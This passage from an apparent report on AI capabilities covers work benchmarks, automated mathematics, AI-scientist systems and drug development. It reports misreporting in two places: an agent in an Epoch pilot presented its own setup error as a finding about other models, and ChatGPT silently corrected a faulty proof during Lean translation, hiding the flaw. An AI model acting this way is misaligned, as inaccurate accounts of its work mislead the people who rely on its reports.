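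### Why tests of professional work disagree

In February 2026 Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with two other tests of professional work.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | mostly research and writing | banking, consulting, corporate law | mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Origin of tasks | written by professionals | written by professionals, then made harder for models | paid projects from the platform Upwork |
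| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | experts, against human work | an AI model, against a list of facts | people, against human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The gap between 74% and 4% does not come from comparing different generations of models. Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and a third-party version of GDPval suggested that it would score above 74% on the original. A stricter pass mark doesn't explain much either, since work passes on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index if it is at least as good as a professional's.

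Task length doesn't explain the differences in scores well, because the APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three and models still did far worse on them than on GDPval. APEX-Agents seems to be harder because the agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files and documents about unrelated clients, while GDPval supplies only relevant material. The Remote Labor Index also supplies only relevant material, but its projects call for polished pictures, sound and three-dimensional models, which AI models are much worse at producing than text. The test conditions also held scores down. Early agents had one hour and little suitable software, and programs such as Photoshop don't run on the test's Linux desktop.

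The Remote Labor Index also contradicts a basic assumption behind time horizons, that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. In July 2026, models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some work that takes people hours. An architect or a film editor therefore can't use METR's trend in software tasks to predict when AI will be able to do their work.

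### From 2.5% to 41% in a year

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI to test how often AI agents can match freelancers on projects. The median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the 10 November leaderboard, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

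Better models account for only part of the rise. By July an agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project. If every run had used the full budget, each acceptable delivery would have cost about $950, compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. On that assumption, the AI could do some of the work, but often at too high a cost.

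The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen, a Dutch news site, objects that a percentage can't keep doubling. It is more sensible to extrapolate the odds (successes divided by failures), which rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, the best score would pass 90% in late summer 2027. The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on one model that scored almost twice as much as its nearest rival, and because the remaining projects may be hard for reasons that more of the same progress doesn't address. But human level is well below 100% here too, since a second freelancer would fall short of the first on some projects.

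Human judges remain necessary for such estimates. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which its average was about right. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was a malformed block. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, and today's agents are bad at using such software. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether they have reached professional quality.

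### Holding a job

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models have to gather their own context, and Epoch judges their work by the same standards as its employees' work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts that as failure because a person would have to find and fix every remaining fault before anyone could use the work.

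The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text allowance, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A careful junior researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and again none met the employee standard. One of them, Fable 5.2, had just matched freelancers on 41% of projects. Hong's tasks come from one small research organisation, Epoch, which keeps the average down by removing tasks that models have mastered. It dropped basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt,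 and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, makes the same distinction in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says this excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. He told the model to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for at most 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and produced the first issues of a newsletter on coming building projects, along with prices and a marketing plan. The work is impressive, but running the business would also require finding customers and keeping them for a year.

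Labour market data are less direct. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This may be because AI narrows the difference between good and average freelancers, so clients choose the cheaper one.

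A 7% fall is small compared with a 41% success rate, but the data end in March 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, so they can't show how clients reacted to the autumn's models. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work for freelancers, and larger AI-related projects don't show that total demand for freelance work has held up.

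### How errors add up

A job consists of many steps that depend on one another, and small error rates multiply. If a worker gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result, the chance of finishing n steps without error is

success = pⁿ

A worker who is right 95% of the time finishes 20 steps without error in only 36% of attempts.

| Right on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
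|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A worker who makes a tenth as many errors per step can take on a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is one way steady progress on single steps could lead to rapid growth in the length of jobs AI can finish.

Catching mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If the worker corrects a share c of the errors, the chance of an uncorrected error on each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). A worker who is right 95% of the time and corrects four errors in five is as reliable as one who is right 99% of the time. People also make many mistakes, and offices rely on reviews and second signatures to catch them. Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. In Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch, for example,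 a minor mistake did damage because it went unnoticed.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, which real models don't quite fit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes. If its errors had come at a constant rate per minute of human working time, it would have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The model therefore failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts, and less often on very long ones. This is probably because there are some tasks a model can't do at all and others it completes almost every time. The flat success rates in the Remote Labor Index suggest the same. Checking each step more carefully won't help much when the model lacks a skill the task requires.

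### Persuasion, and work that still resists

AI has clearly passed human experts at persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026 with the participation of the UK AI Security Institute, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human persuaders, who included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This was true even though the humans could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses.

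In a follow-up study, the experts practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key moments, but it kept its advantage. They tied with it only when the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length. Its advantage therefore came largely from supplying more information faster, not from understanding the other person better. This distinction hardly matters to a campaign that wants to use the AI, since nobody outside an experiment would slow it down. These experiments are stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a document because they compared success at persuading real people. However, they covered only text conversations, and door-to-door canvassing also requires getting people to open the door.

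AI still struggles with architecture and 3D design. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest projects in the Remote Labor Index are those with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a construction drawing or a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. In July the Center for AI Safety showed a ring that Fable 5 had redesigned around a differently cut stone. It was much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone looked unprofessional. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, so a high score on separate design exercises evidently doesn't guarantee a set of files that a client would accept.

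### More code, fewer finished products

Software developers have used AI longer and more heavily than most other professionals, and their output shows that a gain in one step of the work can lead to a smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

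The first two figures can both be right. If writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast without changing the rest, the whole release takes about 77% of the former time, which allows 30% more releases. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and agreeing on changes. The real shares are unknown, and some of the extra activity may be longer or worse code. But if this explanation is roughly right, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56% until AI took over some of the other work.

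The downloads suggest a different limit, which is demand. A developer can release more software without giving people more reasons to want it. Brand and Burnham expect other professions to change as programming has, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. If so, AI could reach expert level on most tasks in a profession while the profession's useful output grew only moderately.

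### Does diffusion take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing methods, developing useful products and adopting them as separate stages, and they hold that there is a limit to how fast organisations and institutions can change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

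Adoption figures seem to contradict this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly 53% of the population had taken up generative AI within three years of its public launch, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons because they ignore how much people use the technology and how expensive a computer was. Opening a chatbot once a week is a much weaker form of adoption than reorganising a law firm around it. Adoption is also uneven, and Bengio and colleagues put it at over half the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

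Capability and adoption are separate forecasts. Patwardhan and colleagues accept that technologies can take decades to spread, and they built GDPval for that reason, since data on adoption and growth show what AI could do only long afterwards. Someone can consistently expect AI to be able to do most legal work as well as a lawyer by 2029 and law firms to change little before 2040. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong argument against forecasts of rapid economic change, but a weak one against a date for the capability itself. The argument is weakest where the developer is also the customer, as when an AI company uses its own models for research.

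The two sides disagree about why the economic effects have been small so far. If institutions are the main cause, the effects will stay small for years after models reach professional quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models haven't been good enough, because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to check and repair it. On their account, the effects should arrive task by task, soon after AI meets the full standard, as happened with Epoch's charts. Freelance work is a good test of the two explanations because a client who hires by the project has no employees to dismiss and no department to reorganise. If AI becomes good enough and cheap enough, demand for freelancers in the affected categories should fall within months. If demand holds up through 2027 while scores on the Remote Labor Index keep rising, either adoption is slow even where it is easiest or the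 index leaves out much of what clients pay for.

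## Autonomous scientific discovery

In research, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so someone has to check whether a proposed answer is right. How easily people can do this explains much of the difference in what AI achieved across fields in 2026. In mathematics, where a computer can do the checking, AI systems settled questions that had been open for decades. In laboratory science, they mostly proposed ideas that people then had to test.

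### The steps of a research project

| Step | What AI does in 2026 | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | suggests follow-up questions and ranks known open problems | nearly all agendas and budgets |
| Form a hypothesis | combines published findings into many candidate ideas | unpublished knowledge, and the choice of which ideas deserve a test |
| Design a test | writes analysis code and laboratory protocols | knowledge of what the equipment and materials can do, safety approval |
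| Carry it out | writes proofs, runs calculations, directs robots through standard procedures | most work at the bench, all work with patients |
| Interpret the result | analyses data and drafts conclusions | the suspicion that a surprising result is an error |
| Convince others | writes papers and machine-checkable proofs | refereeing, replication, explanations that other people can follow |

In pure mathematics, designing a test of a hypothesis and carrying it out both amount to writing a proof, which needs no equipment. An AI system can therefore go from a hypothesis to a result without waiting for anyone. A biologist may need months to find out whether a hypothesis is wrong.

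The degree of autonomy depends on how many of these steps a system takes without a person:

- An assistant does one step on request, such as finding relevant papers.
- An executor carries out a whole plan that a person has made.
- An investigator receives a question, chooses its own methods and returns an answer with evidence.
- An agenda-setter decides which questions deserve attention, divides resources among them and drops the ones that go badly.

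OpenAI's "research intern" is an executor. The "autonomous discoveries" of 2026 were at most the work of investigators, because people had picked the problems.

### What laboratory heads and forecasters projected

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028. In June 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026.

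Other laboratory heads have made larger claims about medicine. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, so the prediction has no fixed date.

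Epoch AI's projection to 2030 is more cautious and distinguishes between kinds of research. Epoch AI expects more software, more mathematical results and more early-stage molecular biology, because people do this work largely at a desk. Research that requires physical work will probably have advanced proportionally less. Epoch AI points out that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development.

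AI has advanced faster in mathematics than either of the cautious forecasts implied. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited proving a substantive new theorem autonomously as an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement. A model did something comparable eight months later. OpenAI's forecast of significant discoveries in 2028 was also more than a year and a half too late for mathematics. Neither error is much evidence about progress in medicine, where the obstacles are different.

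### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because, as TechSpot notes, each attempt clearly passes or fails. Clear checks are also useful after training, since a system that fails 99 times out of 100 can still be valuable if a quick check discards the failures.

Without such a check, claims can be badly wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind more than a thousand of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, corrected him. "Open" on Bloom's website meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. GPT-5 had helped by finding existing papers that he had missed, but it had not discovered any solutions itself.

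The next public test was First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading experts. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI published attempts at all ten in February 2026, made with limited human supervision. At least five were probably right, but experts rejected one that the company had been confident about. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that all the models together had solved perhaps eight, and had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". In his experience, models overstate results from the literature or make a crucial mistake that is hard to spot in a tedious calculation. Checking such a proof by hand may take longer than writing one.

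In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős had believed that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane could grow only slightly faster than *n*. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Related techniques solved other important problems within days, and mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

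OpenAI followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results found by an internal version of Astra. The text needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model. The cost covers only the problems that Astra solved, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

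### A trial with fixed problems and a fixed budget

Epoch AI designed a benchmark to measure that rate. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still unsolved in August 2026 for the benchmark. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

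Each model got one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. These restrictions rule out the mistake of October 2025, since the model couldn't look up a recent solution.

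A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and its total rose to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
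| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three additional solutions all cost more than the original limit, so the score of 3% partly reflects the budget. But more money didn't help with the other 63 problems, which Astra failed to solve in 172 attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. That may still be cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem can take.

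Requiring Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary research. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library didn't yet contain a deep theorem that the disproof relied on. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month. A quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty was solved in about two months. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that demonstrations by AI companies fall short of a systematic study. OpenAI's October model was stronger than Astra, but the company didn't run it under Epoch AI's conditions, so the increase from 2 to 17 doesn't measure how much better it was.

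### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem's official description contains four statements, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

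On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem by an internal model more capable than Astra. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches long and thin, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. The large terms in the equations must cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force on the fluid smooth even as the speed becomes infinite.

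About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt at the same time. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Estimates of the cost depend on whose prices are used. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck spoke of several million dollars, while *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate of about $22 million at the prices a customer would pay.

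OpenAI's staff contributed a good deal of direction:

- They chose the Millennium problems, prompted by a rumour that someone had solved two of them.
- They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents.
- When about 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it.
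- They had another AI tool collect the best ideas of each group and passed these on to the others.

The agents therefore investigated under active supervision, and they had an existing strategy to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into a cascade that ends in a singularity. The remaining gap was that the combined force in their version was no longer smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

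The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models to prove that a singularity can form in the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models.

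OpenAI's proof applies to a fluid pushed by an outside force. According to Scientific American, it solves the Clay problem as written but perhaps not as many experts imagine it, with a fluid that breaks down without being pushed. The force is so important to the method that it may be impossible to remove.

Independent review of the 166-page report was still incomplete in September, when *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) described it. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute considers a solution only after publication in an approved outlet and a waiting period, which its rules set at two years. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, and under those rules no official verdict could come before late 2028. For now, confidence in the result rests mainly on Lean.

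### What a Lean proof guarantees

A proof in Lean starts from a precisely written statement and derives it from accepted axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Epoch AI's benchmark uses another program to check that a model has proved exactly the statement it was given, without adding an assumption. Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely contains bugs, but expects them to produce a false proof very rarely.

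A successful check therefore gives excellent reason to believe the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean defines subtraction of natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who overlooks this convention can write a statement that looks right but means something else, and the kernel would still accept a proof of it.

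The check also doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the Lean code had passed would wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

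They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper inverts an operation N on a function F and has to control how rough the result can be. The two versions of the bound are:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The subscripts count how many derivatives the bound involves, and C and K don't depend on F. The bound claimed in the paper needs four extra derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so its bound is weaker, and it is proved differently. For the pressure in the fluid, the two bounds are hard to compare.

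Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They object to treating the code as a check of the paper, which still needs ordinary peer review. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't prevent a careful person from checking a particular translation.

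A mismatch in an intermediate step hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a singularity exists, but a mathematician who wants to use that step in another proof needs it to be true as written.

### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family answers one problem, the release covers about 9% of the problems posed. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important assumption in theoretical computer science, and a step towards the Riemann Hypothesis, a Millennium problem.

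Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. This left less room for human steering than the Navier–Stokes effort did, so in that respect the results are better evidence of autonomy. However, OpenAI didn't publish its prompts and treated some of the most prominent results differently.

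Verification has only begun. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the collection, and specialists may find more errors as they read it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

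Convincing others, the last step of research, has become the slow step. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hundreds of such papers can take more expert time to read than the field has. Mathematicians who can't understand a proof learn that a statement is true but gain no method for the next problem, and such methods are often the reason a problem is worth solving.

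### AI-scientist systems outside mathematics

Laboratory science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so the systems built for it use AI models to judge the ideas of other AI models before anyone tests them. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google's AI co-scientist.

1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language.
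2. Some agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, while others criticise them.
3. The hypotheses compete in pairs. A model argues both sides and picks a winner, and each hypothesis gains or loses rating points as a chess player does.
4. Further agents combine and improve the leading ideas, which then compete again.
5. The scientist receives a ranked list and decides what to test.

The ratings reflect the models' assessments, so a fashionable but false idea could rank first. People therefore tested some of the proposals. Several existing drugs that the system suggested for a form of leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in a dish. This is encouraging, but many substances that do the same never become treatments.

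The best-known test of the co-scientist was to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The microbiologist José Penadés had spent years finding the answer and hadn't yet published it. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first, that the pieces acquire tails from different viruses. But it had been given a 2023 paper by his team that already described how these pieces take tails from viruses. The system made a useful connection from a question and a strong clue that people had supplied.

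Kosmos, from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, also does data analysis. A person gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and its agents search papers and write analysis code for up to 12 hours. They record what they learn in a shared summary that determines what they try next. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in the system's reports accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements from data analysis but only 58% for those that interpreted the findings or combined them into a larger conclusion, where an error would do most to mislead the next experiment.

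Sakana AI's AI Scientist takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper, running all its experiments on a computer. In 2025 a workshop at a major conference accepted one of its three submitted papers, which Sakana then withdrew as agreed beforehand. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had selected the three papers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently evaluated the system's first version and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that it mistook well-known ideas for new ones. Models have since become much better at programming, so the failure rate is probably out of date. Judging novelty is harder, as the 2025 Erdős episode also showed.

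### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, people chose the question and gathered much of the evidence, and Claude was more an assistant or collaborator than an independent discoverer. Its contribution could still have been valuable, but a forecaster who counts the case as an autonomous discovery would credit Claude with steps that people took.

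The same difficulty affects the dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI and the case of the stolen virus tails. A model may have absorbed the decisive hint from a paper, a conversation or its training data, and it is hard to separate the model's own contribution afterwards. Epoch AI's sealed environment largely solves this for mathematics. A biologist could do something similar by recording everything the model receives, and by recording its prediction before the experiment.

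### Robotic laboratories and human hands

A self-driving laboratory connects an AI system to machines that mix, heat and measure. Software chooses a batch of experiments, robots carry them out overnight, and the results determine the next batch. Many such laboratories choose by expected improvement:

EI(x) = average of max(f(x) − best so far, 0)

Here f(x) is the unknown result of experiment x, and the average is over all values possible under the model. An experiment scores well if the model predicts a good result, or if its prediction is so uncertain that a very good one is possible. Choosing experiments by this score avoids testing every combination of ingredients.

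In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed about 36,000 reactions in a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by 40%. The task suited automation because the robots could repeat one kind of reaction and measure the yield each time. The result covered a single standard protein, and the companies reported it themselves. Independent checks matter for such claims. In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley claimed that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but chemists who reanalysed the data concluded that it had made none. The robots had worked, but the software had analysed the measurements incorrectly.

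Most laboratories have no such robots, so people must do the bench work by hand. This matters for safety as well as for science. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that represent the practical work of producing a virus.

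Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so the models gave no significant advantage. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large advantage from those models, but not a moderate one. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the result may not apply to them.

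### One drug, from idea to approval

The development of rentosertib, a drug candidate for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows which stages of drug development take the most time. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and had a candidate after about 18 months. In a mid-stage trial (Xu et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025), 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres with the placebo, but the groups were too small to settle whether the drug works. The last two rows below give typical times for a drug of this kind, for stages that rentosertib hasn't yet gone through.

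| Stage | Approximate time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target, design a molecule | 1.5 years | ideas, chemistry, tests in cells |
| Safety studies in animals | 1 year | length of dosing, manufacture |
| First trials in people | 1 year | raising the dose in cautious steps |
| Mid-stage trials | 1.5 years | finding patients, treating them |
| Large final trials | 3 years | finding hundreds of patients, treating each for a year |
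| Regulator's review | 1 year | examining the evidence |

If AI did the first stage instantly, the whole process would shrink from nine years to seven and a half. A drug conceived by AI in January 2027 would be approved in mid-2034. AI can also speed up paperwork and patient recruitment, but it can't shorten the time patients must spend in treatment. A company must also treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

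Amodei's reply is that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

where δ is the effect of the drug and σ is the natural variation between patients. If lung capacity varies by 250 millilitres and the drug improves it by 50, a trial needs about 400 patients per group. A drug that improves it by 100 needs about 100. Better predictions could also spare companies many failures. Roughly one drug in ten that enters human trials gains approval, so raising that to one in five would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials, even if each took as long as before.

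The first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year, which supports Amodei's view that drug development need not take as long as it usually does. But the vaccines worked extremely well, infections were so common that trials produced results within months, and governments paid for manufacturing before those results were known. A drug for a disease that worsens over years has none of these advantages. Its developers could save time by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as a substance in the blood, but they would first need long studies to show that the sign predicts how patients fare.

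Prediction has already replaced experiments on a large scale in the study of protein structure. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, each of which can take months or years to measure in the laboratory. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century and stored in one public database. Nobody has a comparable record of how drugs affect patients, and collecting one would take many of the slow experiments that such predictions are supposed to replace.

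## Automating AI research

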